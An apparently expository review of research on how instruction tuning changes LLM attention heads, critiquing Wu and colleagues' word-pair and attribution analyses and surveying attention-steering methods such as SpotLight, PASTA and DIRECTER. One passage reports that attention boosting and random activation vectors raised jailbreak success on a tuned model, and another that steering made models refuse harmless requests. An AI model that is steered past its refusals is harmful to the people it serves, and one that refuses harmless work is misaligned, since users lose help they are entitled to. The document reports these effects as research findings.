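Scaling a dimension by a positive number preserves the order of its values, so the word lists stay the same, but rotation can change them. The two dimensions in the example could form a single plane, in which case the 45-degree turn would be allowed. A half turn would reverse the sign of both dimensions and replace the top 100 words with the bottom 100. Splitting the score into planes instead of single dimensions would avoid the problem, because neither rotation nor scaling changes a plane's total contribution.

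The two models can still be partly compared because Vicuna starts from LLaMA's weights, and therefore from the same axes. Training follows the slope of the error, which is flat in any direction that leaves the head's behavior unchanged, so tuning is unlikely to rotate a plane much. Some drift is still possible because common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately. A large difference between the two lists therefore probably reflects a real change in the head.

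The size of the change is less certain. If both models had started from a rotated but equivalent copy of LLaMA, the same tuning could have produced a larger or smaller percentage, and different words might have gained pairs. Researchers could test whether the result depends on the choice of axes by applying the same random rotations to the planes of both models and repeating the analysis for many such rotations.

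### Heads rarely read plain embeddings

The formula uses a word's embedding as each head's input. This is nearly accurate in the first layer, but a head in layer 20 receives a representation to which 19 layers have added their results. Dar and colleagues defend the approximation on the grounds that these additions are in the same space as the embeddings. They ran GPT-2 on 60 film reviews and compared the top words for the running representation with those for the most active weights. The two sets overlapped more than expected by chance. The test covered the value and output weights and the feed-forward networks, but not the query and key weights.

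McCormick, in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, tried a similar reading on BERT. He multiplied a word's embedding by a head's combined query and key weights, then looked for the closest embeddings. He judged that the method works in at least the first few layers. One head in the first layer, for example, matched "drive" with "disk", "disc" and "wheel", which could help settle the meaning of "drive". But even in these early layers, many words matched only BERT's special tokens, and others matched fragments with no apparent connection. Wu and colleagues found the largest changes in the later layers, where the approximation is weakest.

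The formula also omits position. With rotary encoding, the score of two words depends on the distance between them, but the formula gives the score they would have at the same position, which two tokens never share. In the worked example, a quarter turn of the plane changes the key of "essay" from (4, 4) to (−4, 4), and its score with "write" falls from 32 to 0. The fastest plane makes a quarter turn in less than two tokens, and the slowest takes more than 10,000. A fast plane can't represent a stable relation between two words, but its dimensions count as much as any others toward the final list.

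The method also omits normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before a head computes its queries and keys. Dar and colleagues argue that they can ignore this step because it changes a vector's length and not its direction. But length affects the ranking, because a word with a long embedding can enter a dimension's top 100 even if it points less closely in that direction than a word with a shorter embedding. Normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which changes the vector's direction. Tuning can alter those factors and so change a head's attention without changing its word pairs.

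### The filter makes any list look sensible

The filter keeps only pairs of words that have similar GloVe vectors, so it is unsurprising that the surviving pairs make sense. If a word's similarities follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of words exceed its threshold. Up to 250 of 10,000 random pairs could then pass in each dimension, so a head with random weights would also yield plausible pairs. Running the procedure on such a head would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the filter.

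The published lists for the last layer give some reason for concern. They include reasonable pairs such as smile–smiled, conference–tournament and encryption–processor, but many pairs consist of two first names, two surnames or two short words from European languages. Such words tend to be similar in GloVe regardless of the head. Some pairs also recur in several heads, such as attributed–caused, which is among the most frequent pairs in heads 25 and 27.

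The same filter applies before and after tuning, so it can't create a difference by itself, but it can hide one. To follow "Summarize this email", a model has to connect "summarize" with "email", and the GloVe vectors for these words may not be similar enough to pass the filter. The procedure would then miss a head that learned this connection, but could still detect one that learned to relate "summarize" to "describe".

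The lists also don't seem to show which word is the query and which is the key, since nearly all the printed pairs are in alphabetical order. The distinction matters because a head that attends from "essay" back to "write" has a different function from one that attends from "write" back to "essay".

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that individual pairs often show an insightful relation, but that together they do not form a concise concept for the head. For example, one dimension in a late layer of LLaMA mostly pairs computing terms, such as icon–keyboard. After tuning, it gains GPU–motherboard and loses convinced–confused, but it also gains mongo–staat, and the researchers concede that the new relations may not be valid.

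### Reading queries and keys through learned features

Several newer methods replace words with features. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, ideally standing for one recognisable kind of content. Researchers can train the dictionary on the layer that feeds a head, so they don't have to assume that deep heads read plain embeddings.

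The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* applies this idea to Google's Gemma 2. It uses about 16,000 features from one layer to read the query and key weights of the next, as Dar and colleagues did with words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also uses the weights to compute the score between every two features. It then looks for "query specialists", features that concentrate their attention on a few others, and "key hubs", which attract strong attention from several.

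Other methods use features to explain the attention on a particular text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and add the results to graphs that trace how a model arrives at its output. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) first separates each query and key into an average and a remainder. Multiplying them out gives four terms:

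q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · k̄ + δq · δk

The second term shows which tokens attract a head's attention whatever the query is, and the last term shows which specific combinations of query and token attract it. The word-pair method does not separate the two, so a verb could gain many pairs either because the head now attends to it from every query or because the head has learned specific relations between the verb and other words.

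Some methods work without a dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a specific hypothesis about what a head looks for. They studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruit, from a list. From 2,000 prompts, they collected the query at the last token, the keys of items in the requested category (k₊) and the keys of other items (k₋), and computed

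ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

where E is the average over prompts. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, and the main directions of ΔC show where queries and keys match when the category matches. One direction was enough for each of five categories. Rotating the axes rotates these directions with them, so the result does not depend on how the head happens to arrange its dimensions.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect attention. They swapped the part of one item's key that lies along the five directions with the same part of another's. This moved attention from one item to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal. Swapping along five random directions moved far less. Some attention did not move even with the original five, so the head also uses information that the method missed. No comparable test was done on Wu and colleagues' word pairs.

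To study instruction tuning, researchers could use the same approach to contrast the keys of instruction verbs with those of other verbs, in both the base and the tuned model. Lee and colleagues applied it only to tuned models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The approach requires researchers to know in advance what to look for, and in the toy experiments it became unreliable when a head had to fit more features than it had dimensions.

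If researchers train a feature dictionary on the base model, some of its features may fit the tuned model poorly, so a difference in scores between the two models could come from the features as well as from the head. All these methods also depend on text, which Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid, because researchers need it to train the dictionary or to collect the queries and keys. That dependence can mislead researchers, because a head's behavior on broad data can look quite different from its behavior on a specific dataset. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal from Anthropic, introduced a tool called HeadVis partly for this reason.

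## Do tuned heads relate more words to instruction verbs?

Tuned heads relate more words to instruction verbs in the first eight layers, according to a test by Wu and colleagues on LLaMA and Mistral 7B. In those layers, heads that gained word pairs containing an instruction verb outnumbered heads that lost them by about two to one, while gains and losses for ordinary verbs were roughly balanced. The evidence is moderate at best, because it comes from two pairs of models from 2023, does not clearly extend to the deeper layers, and concerns the heads' weights rather than what they attend to in a prompt.

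### The test and its result

Wu and colleagues used the lists of word pairs they had extracted from each head's query and key weights to compare 45 instruction verbs with 3,000 verbs common in general English. For each verb, they counted the pairs containing it in each head's list before and after tuning, and excluded heads where the count did not change. The verb's score is the share of the remaining heads where the count rose. They averaged these scores within each group of verbs, separately for four bands of eight layers.

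Suppose the number of pairs with "summarize" changes in 20 of the 256 heads in layers 1 to 8, rising in 13 and falling in 7. The verb's score is then 13/20, or 65%. A score of 50% means that as many heads gained pairs as lost them, as a random reshuffling of pairs would produce on average.

The results for layers 1 to 8 were as follows.

| Models | Instruction verbs | Frequent verbs | Difference | p-value |
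|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Vicuna | 65.96% | 49.61% | 16.35 points | 0.0050 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 68.92% | 52.72% | 16.20 points | 0.0114 |

Neither family showed a significant difference in the three deeper bands. The frequent verbs stayed close to 50%, so tuning did not add pairs for every kind of verb.

The percentages are easy to misread because the caption of the published table describes them as the percentage of heads "encoding certain verbs", which suggests that two thirds of all heads do so. In the example, the 13 heads that gained pairs are only 5% of the 256. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each change. If the 13 heads gained one pair each and the other seven lost three each, there would be eight fewer pairs with "summarize" overall, but the score would still be 65%.

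Wu and colleagues' test uses no prompts, so it cannot establish their conclusion that attention heads have "a direct influence on understanding user instructions".

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Two model families and four bands make eight comparisons. If tuning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about one in three. To reduce this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by eight, which gives 0.00625. LLaMA's p-value is below this threshold, but Mistral's is not.

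That correction is arguably too strict, since the Mistral test can count as a repetition of the LLaMA test, and the two differences are almost the same size. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.0006, which would remain significant after correction for four bands. But the two tests are not fully independent, because they use the same 45 verbs. If those verbs are unusual in some way unrelated to instructions, both families could show the same misleading difference.

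The verbs also differ greatly from one another. The standard deviations in the table range from 27 to 42 points, out of a possible maximum of about 50. The average in LLaMA's lowest band is 65.96%. If every instruction verb in that band had scored at least 50%, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 23 points. Some verbs must therefore have scored below 50%, meaning they lost pairs in more heads than they gained them in.

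If each head's count for a verb were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other heads, the scores would have a standard deviation of 50/√n points, where n is the number of heads that changed. With 100 heads, that is 5 points. The observed standard deviations of 27 to 42 points correspond to between one and four heads. Either each verb's count changed in only a few heads, which makes its score very noisy, or a verb tends to gain or lose in many heads at once, perhaps because the heads respond to a common cause.

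The verbs are not independent observations either. Words such as "describe", "explain" and "summarize" have similar meanings, so pairs of them easily pass the GloVe filter. One new pair, such as describe–explain, raises the count for two instruction verbs. The 3,000 frequent verbs are more varied, and a new pair among them affects a much smaller share of the group. A standard significance test treats the 45 verbs as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

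### The test changed between versions

Wu and colleagues released their paper in September 2023 and revised it in February and April 2024. In the first version, they tested only LLaMA and Vicuna, with 34 instruction verbs and 1,000 frequent verbs. They took the 16 most common verbs in the Self-Instruct data and added others by hand to cover common uses of GPT-3. They also used a different measure, the percentage of heads that had no pairs with a verb before tuning and at least one afterwards.

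| Layers | Instruction verbs | Frequent verbs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 28.78% | 14.53% | 0.0180 |
| 9–16 | 23.70% | 14.03% | 0.0540 |
| 17–24 | 19.02% | 15.29% | 0.3535 |
| 25–32 | 10.91% | 14.63% | 0.0781 |

This measure counts the heads that a verb enters but not the heads it leaves, so a verb that entered 20% of heads and left another 20% would score the same as one that entered 20% without leaving any. The final measure corrects this by comparing gains with losses.

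The first version treated any p-value below 0.1 as significant and so reported an effect in layers 1 to 16. The researchers did not comment on the last band of layers, where the difference is significant by the same standard but in the opposite direction, with fewer heads gaining their first pair with an instruction verb than with a frequent verb. The introduction to the final version still places the increase "especially in the bottom and middle layers", although that version's table shows a significant increase only in the lowest band.

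The p-values in the first version also fit poorly with 34 verbs. For the lowest band, a t-test that allows for unequal variances would give about 0.003 from the printed averages and standard deviations, not 0.0180. In all four bands, the printed p-values match a test on about 20 instruction verbs. Some verbs may have dropped out, perhaps because they never appeared in any head's pairs. If this is an error, it makes the result look weaker than it was.

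In the February 2024 revision, Wu and colleagues used 35 instruction verbs and narrowed the lowest band to layers 1 to 4, where the verbs scored 78.46%. All three versions point to a gain in the lowest layers, which is some evidence that the finding does not depend on one list or measure. But these are mostly new analyses of the same two models, so they do not show that another tuned model would behave the same way.

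Newer work tends to cite the finding without testing it. Ren and Wang, for example, cite it as a sign of "deep representational changes rather than superficial formatting shifts". Repeating the verb test would be fairly easy, because it needs only the models' weights and a public set of word vectors. Testing several tuned versions of one base model would be especially useful, since it would show how much the scores vary between training runs.

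### Could something other than instructions explain the gain?

The 3,000 comparison verbs are frequent in general English, but the effect of tuning may depend on how often a word occurs in the tuning data. Verbs such as "classify" and "summarize" are uncommon in ordinary text but common in requests to a chatbot. Vicuna was tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, so any word typical of such conversations might gain pairs. If "email", "paragraph" and "Python" gained as much as "write", the finding would concern the vocabulary of chatbot conversations in general. The published test includes only verbs, so it cannot rule this out.

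A change in the embeddings could also produce the result without any change in the heads. If tuning makes the embedding of "write" 5% longer, the word moves up the list for every dimension where its dot product with the query or key column is positive. It can then enter the top 100 in many heads at once.

Instruction tuning could plausibly have changed the verbs' embeddings, because full fine-tuning usually updates embeddings too. LLaMA has separate tables for reading and predicting words, and the error signal reaches a word's entry in the reading table only when the word occurs in the training text, so words that users often write receive more updates. A changed embedding would also help explain the wide spread of scores, since it would shift a verb's count in the same direction in many heads. In the first version, a typical instruction verb newly appeared in 28.78% of the heads in layers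 1 to 8, or about 74 heads, which suggests that such changes were not limited to a few heads.

The pattern across layers is evidence against this explanation. A longer embedding should raise a verb's count at every depth, but the gain fades in the deeper layers. Researchers could settle the question by scoring both models' heads with LLaMA's embeddings, so that only the query and key weights differ.

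The choice of verbs needs a similar check. Researchers could draw many random groups of 45 verbs from the comparison list, matching the instruction verbs in frequency and in how similar they are to one another, and count how often a group shows a 16-point gap. This would address both the overlap between related verbs and the doubts about the significance test.

### Overall change grows with depth, the gain for verbs does not

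Wu and colleagues also measured how much of each head's list changed, regardless of which words it contained. The change was larger in deeper layers, rising from 30.95% to 35.81% in the first version, with the highest values in layers 21 to 28.

The slope means that, in lists of 100 pairs, heads in the later layers lost only about four more pairs than heads in the first layers. For an individual head, noise in the lists could easily be larger than that difference, although an average over many heads is more reliable.

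Single dimensions changed less, from 20.52% in the first layers to 22.99% in the last. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that individual dimensions keep their behavior while heads combine them in new ways. However, the figures for heads and dimensions are hard to compare because their top pairs are chosen differently. A head's top pairs are the ones that most dimensions share, while a single dimension's are the ones with the highest GloVe similarity. Tuning does not alter the GloVe vectors, so a dimension's list should be more stable even if tuning affects both equally.

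So the deepest layers have the largest turnover of pairs but no clear gain for instruction verbs. Both can be true because a head can exchange many pairs without favoring any type of word. For example, the late-layer dimension that mostly pairs computing terms gained VM–motherboard and tab–keyboard after tuning, besides GPU–motherboard. Wu and colleagues suggest that tuning may "distill" a dimension's behavior in this way by strengthening its main theme. None of the pairs they quote contains a typical instruction verb, so this dimension contributes to the late-layer turnover but provides no evidence about the gain for verbs.

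Later papers sometimes merge the two findings. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that determine whether a model relies on a false statement in its prompt or a fact it learned in training. They cite Wu and colleagues as showing that tuning concentrates its changes in the "lower and middle layers". They contrast this with earlier evidence that the heads handling such conflicts are in later layers, and ask whether tuning moves those heads to lower layers.

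Wu and colleagues found a gain for one class of words in the low layers, but their measure of overall change was higher in the later layers. Contrasting their results with the evidence Pandere and colleagues later found that tuning adjusts late heads is therefore a misreading. That evidence is consistent with the word-pair results but does not confirm them, because it concerns how much a head affects an answer, not the word pairs associated with it.

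### Low-layer verbs and deep-layer sensitivity to requests

Gao and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers, tuning made attention among a sentence's words more sensitive to a preceding request. This effect seems to occur at the opposite end of the network from the gain for instruction verbs.

Both can be true, because information that an early head moves is available to every later layer. Suppose a head in layer 5 of the tuned model relates more words to "translate". At each word of the sentence, it then adds a trace of "translate" to the running representation. A head in layer 25 computes its scores from representations that contain this trace:

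score = ((xᵢ + tᵢ) W_Q) · ((xⱼ + tⱼ) W_K)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of two words in the sentence without the request, and tᵢ and tⱼ are the traces that the earlier layers add when the request is present. The traces can change the score even if tuning leaves W_Q and W_K unchanged. A change in the word pairs of early heads could therefore change the attention patterns of late heads.

Researchers could test this by copying the query and key weights of layers 1 to 8 from Vicuna into LLaMA and repeating the experiment with requests. If the hybrid's late layers reacted to the request more strongly than LLaMA's do, the early heads would be at least part of the cause. If not, the cause would be other weights, such as those of the feed-forward networks, which can also strengthen the trace as it passes through the layers.

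The low-layer pattern may also come from the method, which is least accurate for late heads. A late head might learn to attend to a property computed by earlier layers, such as whether a token belongs to a translation request. The method would miss this because no single word's embedding represents that property. The lack of a significant gain in the deeper layers is therefore weak evidence that tuned heads there ignore instruction verbs.

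### Changes in the feed-forward networks

Wu and colleagues also looked for changes in the feed-forward networks. They found the 300 main directions in each network's output weights, listed the 15 words closest to each direction, and had ChatGPT describe what the words had in common and name tasks it could be used for. Between LLaMA and Vicuna, the share of directions suited to coding rose from 28.64% to 29.45% and the share for writing from 51.47% to about 53%, while the share for translation fell from 26.27% to 25.30%. In Mistral, coding rose from 29.72% to 31.90% and mathematics from 4.75% to 5.31%, but writing did not rise. The balance between meaning, grammar, word structure and sound did not change significantly in either family. The shifts are small, and the 300 directions cover only about 22% of the variation in the weights. The p-values for LLaMA and Vicuna match a test on five repetitions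 of ChatGPT's labelling, so they indicate whether the labels are stable, not whether another tuned model would show the same shift.

### Does the gain explain why tuning only the attention layers works?

Developers often tune a model without updating all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

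If W has m rows and n columns and the rank of the update is r, LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can choose which matrices to adapt, and many have followed the original LoRA paper in adapting only those in the attention layers.

Wu and colleagues suggest that their results support tuning only the attention weights, because attention heads learn relations with instruction verbs directly. They also suggest that their feed-forward results explain the benefits of training all the weights. Together, these suggestions would fit almost any outcome, since the learned verb relations could explain why attention-only tuning did well, and the missing feed-forward changes could explain why it did badly.

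Later comparisons favor the feed-forward layers. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that adapting only the feed-forward layers reached the same minimum loss as adapting both those and the attention layers. Adapting only the attention layers did clearly worse, and it still did worse when a higher rank gave it the same number of trainable parameters.

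SemanticDiff's *Method comparison* records a smaller check by the developers of PEFT, a Hugging Face library for this kind of tuning. They compared rank-32 updates to the query and value weights with rank-10 updates to the feed-forward weights. Both versions trained about the same number of parameters because the feed-forward matrices are larger. The feed-forward version had a higher test accuracy than the attention version, which reached 48.2%. The attention version left the key weights frozen, so it doesn't show everything attention-only tuning can do.

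These results show that tuning attention alone is not especially effective, so there is no longer a special advantage for the gain for verbs to explain. They do not show that attention is unimportant. Tuning only the attention layers still improves a model, and a model tuned only in its feed-forward networks still relies on its existing attention heads, because feed-forward networks cannot move information between tokens.

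A model may not need to relate more words to instruction verbs to follow instructions. LoRA on the feed-forward layers alone leaves the embeddings and all query and key weights unchanged, so every head would have the same word pairs before and after tuning, and the verb test would find no change. If such a model follows instructions as well as one with updated attention layers, it can do so without relating any new words to "write" or "summarize" in its weights. The heads' attention patterns could still change.

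The experiments of Hewitt and colleagues suggest the same thing. They tuned some models on responses without instructions, and others on instructions and responses from a single narrow domain, such as poetry. The models tuned on a single domain still followed quite different requests, such as requests for recipes. A model tuned on poetry has little chance to learn new relations for verbs such as "classify" or "translate". The gain Wu and colleagues measured could still help a model follow instructions more reliably, or it could be a by-product of training on text in which these verbs are common.

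## Do a tuned model's answers depend more on the instruction?

Instruction words seem to matter more, relative to the rest of the prompt, for Vicuna's responses than for LLaMA's. Wu and colleagues found this using gradient attribution, but the difference is modest, and their method can't show that the instruction words caused a model to comply. Later experiments come closer to showing this by increasing a tuned model's attention to the instruction while it writes. The model then usually follows the instruction somewhat more often, but the rest of the answer sometimes gets worse.

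### From a drop in probability to a score

For a prompt token x and a response token y, the drop in probability that Wu and colleagues use as their measure of importance is

I = p(y | prompt and response so far) − p(y | the same text without x)

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every prompt token, so they treat removal as replacing the token's embedding e with zeros and use the slope of the probability:

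I ≈ (∂p/∂e) · e

Like any attribution, this estimate covers the whole network and is not an attention weight. A head can give "Summarize" a weight of 0.67 even though the word has almost no importance, because the information the head moves doesn't affect the answer.

A slope gives a poor estimate of the effect of removing a word when the response's probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a response word has the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = 5, and that "Summarize" contributes 6 to z and "email" contributes 3. Removing "Summarize" lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.27, a drop of 0.72, and removing "email" lowers it by 0.11. Multiplying the slope at z = 5 by each word's contribution gives estimated drops of only 0.04 and 0.02.

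Raw drops are also hard to compare between response words, because models are usually more confident about common words such as "the" than about rare, meaningful ones. So for each response token, Wu and colleagues divide every importance by the largest, multiply by ten and round up. In the example, the true drops give "Summarize" a score of 10 and "email" a score of 2, while the estimates give 10 and 5. To reduce noise from the approximation, they then set every score of 7 or lower to zero.

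This rescaling discards the size of the effect. Drops of 0.30 and 0.24 become 10 and 8, and so do drops of 0.003 and 0.0024. For every response token, some prompt word scores 10, even if the token depends almost entirely on what the model has just written. A high score shows that a word matters more than the other prompt words, but the response may still depend little on the prompt.

### Importance density

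To summarise a prompt word's influence on a whole response, Wu and colleagues divide the sum of its scores by their 4-norm:

density = Σ S / (Σ S⁴)^(1/4)

If a word scores 8 on four response words and 0 on the rest, the sum is 32, the 4-norm is 11.31 and the density is 2.83. If it scores 8 on only one response word, the density is 1.

The paper says that, of two words with the same total, the one with the larger maximum has the higher density, but its formula gives that word the lower density. For example, five scores of 8 and four scores of 10 both add up to 40, but their densities are 3.34 and 2.83. The formula suits the researchers' purpose better than their description does, since they want to know whether instruction words influence the response throughout.

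The cut-off keeps only scores of 8, 9 and 10, so a word's density is close to the number of response tokens it matters for, raised to the power of ¾. Density therefore grows with the length of the response, even if the word matters for the same share of tokens. A word that matters for 10 of 100 tokens has a density of about 5.6, and one that matters for 20 of 200 has about 9.5. Wu and colleagues normalise the densities to make different examples comparable, but don't explain how.

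### Higher density in Vicuna and in responses that follow the request

Wu and colleagues marked the instruction sentences in prompts from three test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 300 from LIMA, which draws mainly on online question-and-answer sites, and 80 from MT-Bench. They also judged whether each response followed the user's request. The table shows the average density of the instruction words.

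| Test set | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

The paper describes two of the three differences between Vicuna and LLaMA as significant, but all three reported p-values are below 0.05. The differences are 0.28 to 0.63 standard deviations, so the two models' distributions overlap a great deal. The gap between responses that followed the instruction and those that didn't is larger, at 0.67 to 0.98 standard deviations.

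All these densities are low. A word that scored above 7 on every token of a 300-token response, the maximum length, would have a density of 72. Unless the normalisation shrank the figures, a typical instruction word was among the most important prompt words for only a few response tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that tuning makes the response "constantly conditioned" on the instruction.

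In one of the paper's examples, the models have to identify the tone of an email from a list that includes "worried" and "formal". Vicuna and LLaMA both begin by repeating the email, but only Vicuna goes on to analyse its tone. In a map of Vicuna's scores, the instruction words are bright across much of the response. The words of the email are bright mainly along a diagonal, where the model is copying them one after another.

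### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

Wu and colleagues labelled a response "followed" if it contained some usable information, even if it was badly organised, and "unfollowed" if it was random or merely repetitive. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a model obeys detailed requirements. The unfollowed groups may also be small. Judging from Vicuna's averages, about 78% of its MT-Bench responses counted as followed, which would leave about 17 that did not.

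A response that drifts off topic will depend less on the instruction, whatever caused the drift. An easy prompt could also raise both the density and the chance of a good answer. Either effect would make the density correlate with compliance, even if the instruction words' greater influence did not cause the model to comply.

The comparison of Vicuna with LLaMA has the same problem, because each model's densities come from its own responses. If Vicuna follows more instructions, its average will be higher even if both models use instruction words in the same way when they succeed. On LIMA, LLaMA's average is almost identical to the average for Vicuna's responses that didn't follow the instruction. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both models the same response text and measuring how much each relies on the prompt to predict it.

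Wu and colleagues also describe cases where the density does not match how well Vicuna responded. Asked whether job creation or technological progress should come first, Vicuna repeated the question's wording in four contradictory sentences, yet the instruction words had high densities. In another case, Vicuna successfully shortened a wordy sentence, but the influential instruction words were "The sentence you" rather than "Rewrite". The labels "Input:" and "Output:" also had a strong influence. They suggest that Vicuna only appeared to follow the instruction in the second case, but the attribution could equally be wrong.

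### The middle of the prompt

Language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern within sentences. They split each sentence of their prompts into quarters, and in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, the first and last quarters had a larger share of the importance than the middle two. The difference was smaller in the tuned models. Grammar could explain part of this pattern, since a request often starts with its verb, and the result may not apply to the middle of a long document.

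*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a model's attention can affect how much it neglects the middle of a long prompt. The paper's method, SEKA, raises attention to chosen tokens by strengthening the parts of their keys that distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. Li, Niu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. SEKA turned the usual dip in accuracy for the middle passages into a peak when applied to passages 5 to 25, but made the dip slightly worse when applied to all 30. When they limited the change to 41 to 48 of the 288 sets of key weights in the 8B base model, accuracy became roughly even across positions, with little loss at the ends.

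### Raising attention to the instruction

Several methods raise attention to the instruction by adding a constant B to the scores of its tokens before the softmax. This multiplies the weight of the instruction tokens relative to every other token by eᴮ, which reduces attention to the text that the instruction applies to.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added the same constant in every head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing its size on separate validation prompts. Success at adopting a requested persona rose from 86% to 92.5%, and success at expressing a requested emotion rose from 69% to 88%. Accuracy on factual questions stayed at 62.5%, and success at avoiding toxic text fell from 64% to 62%, well within the margin of error.

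The largest gain was on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to overcome a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Their success rate rose from 0% to 59%, but adding a random vector to the model's internal representations raised it to 82.5%. The gain may therefore come more from disrupting the model's refusals than from better use of the instruction.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, a method that raises the instruction's share of attention only when it falls below a target. If an attention head gives the instruction 2% of its attention and the target is 10%, SpotLight raises the share to 9.3%. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven tuned models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count. SpotLight increased the proportion of prompts for which a model met every requirement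 by 5 to 11 percentage points.

SpotLight also cut the average loss of accuracy over five-turn conversations from 18.2% to 9.3%. Repeating the instructions at every turn, without changing attention, limited the loss to about 5% in the model used for that comparison.

The size of the benefit varies between studies. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on IFEval from 42% to 51%. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tested it on the same model with the same 10% target and found a rise from 73.5% to 76.3%. Both teams had another language model rewrite the prompts to separate the task from the requirements, but they used different models for the rewriting, which may explain part of the difference.

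### When the instruction receives too much attention

Kang and Kim compared SpotLight with an earlier method, PASTA, which in selected heads reduces attention to everything except the instruction. At its original setting, PASTA multiplies the other tokens' weights by 0.01, so an instruction with 2% of a head's attention ends up with 67%. The weaker setting multiplies them by 0.1, and the same instruction ends up with 17%. SpotLight's strong setting is a target of 30%, and its weak setting is a target of 10%.

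They also gave the model mathematics problems with a required answer format, and scored the format and the solution separately.

| Method | IFEval | Format correct | Solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, strong | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, weak | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, strong | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
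| SpotLight, weak | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

With strong steering, the model almost always used the required format but solved far fewer problems. The weak settings did less damage, but Kang and Kim selected them using IFEval itself, which may have inflated the IFEval scores. On the mathematics problems, a few examples in the prompt worked as well as the best intervention.

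DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's method, limits the damage by checking each token. It multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by 100 and keeps the resulting next token only if the unmodified model assigns it at least half the probability of its own top choice. Otherwise it reduces the number of modified layers and tries again. The multiplication makes attention to the instruction more extreme but doesn't raise it everywhere. It also multiplies negative scores by 100, so a head that gave an instruction token little attention may now give it none.

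Other side effects appear in open-ended answers. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With SpotLight set to a target of 40%, the model described sadness and didn't define art. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that higher targets made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded dangerous. They saw no improvement on requirements such as being helpful or supportive.

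Too much attention to a requirement may also hurt unmodified models. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added five requirements that its solution already met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved 91.4% of them on average, and most open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82%.

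They then compared attention in successful and failed solutions to mathematics problems, using the last four layers of seven models. The models attended more to the added requirements in failed solutions, especially towards the end. This is again a correlation, and mistakes in a calculation might cause the shift in attention. But it is consistent with strong steering making models worse at mathematics. Too little attention to the requirements can also be a problem. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) links some failures to follow instructions to step-by-step reasoning, which draws attention away from the requirements.

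### Does the gain come from the instruction?

Changing a model's attention might help for reasons unrelated to the instruction, so Kang and Kim also applied DIRECTER to random tokens in the prompt. Average IFEval accuracy across whole prompts and single requirements was 77.5% without DIRECTER, 81.8% when they applied it to the instruction tokens and 79.2% when they applied it to random ones. Using random tokens produced about 40% of the gain from using instruction tokens, although the 1.1-point margin of error on the random-token score makes that share uncertain. Some of the random tokens may have belonged to the instruction.

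Li and colleagues ran a similar control for SEKA, with an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they". SEKA raised Gemma3-4B's score from 41 to 82, while strengthening random directions in the same heads raised it only to 54. Strengthening random directions in every head cut Qwen3-4B's score from 93 to 42. The choice of directions and the choice of heads both clearly matter. However, SEKA raised Qwen3-4B's score by only two points, and putting asterisks around the instruction did slightly better.

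Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering every head worked best. Steering a single head, or all the heads of a single layer, often made Llama 3.1 8B worse than no steering at all, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on any one head. Steering also helped with text other than instructions. When they raised attention to the relevant facts in a question-answering task, the same model's exact answers rose from 54% to 59%.

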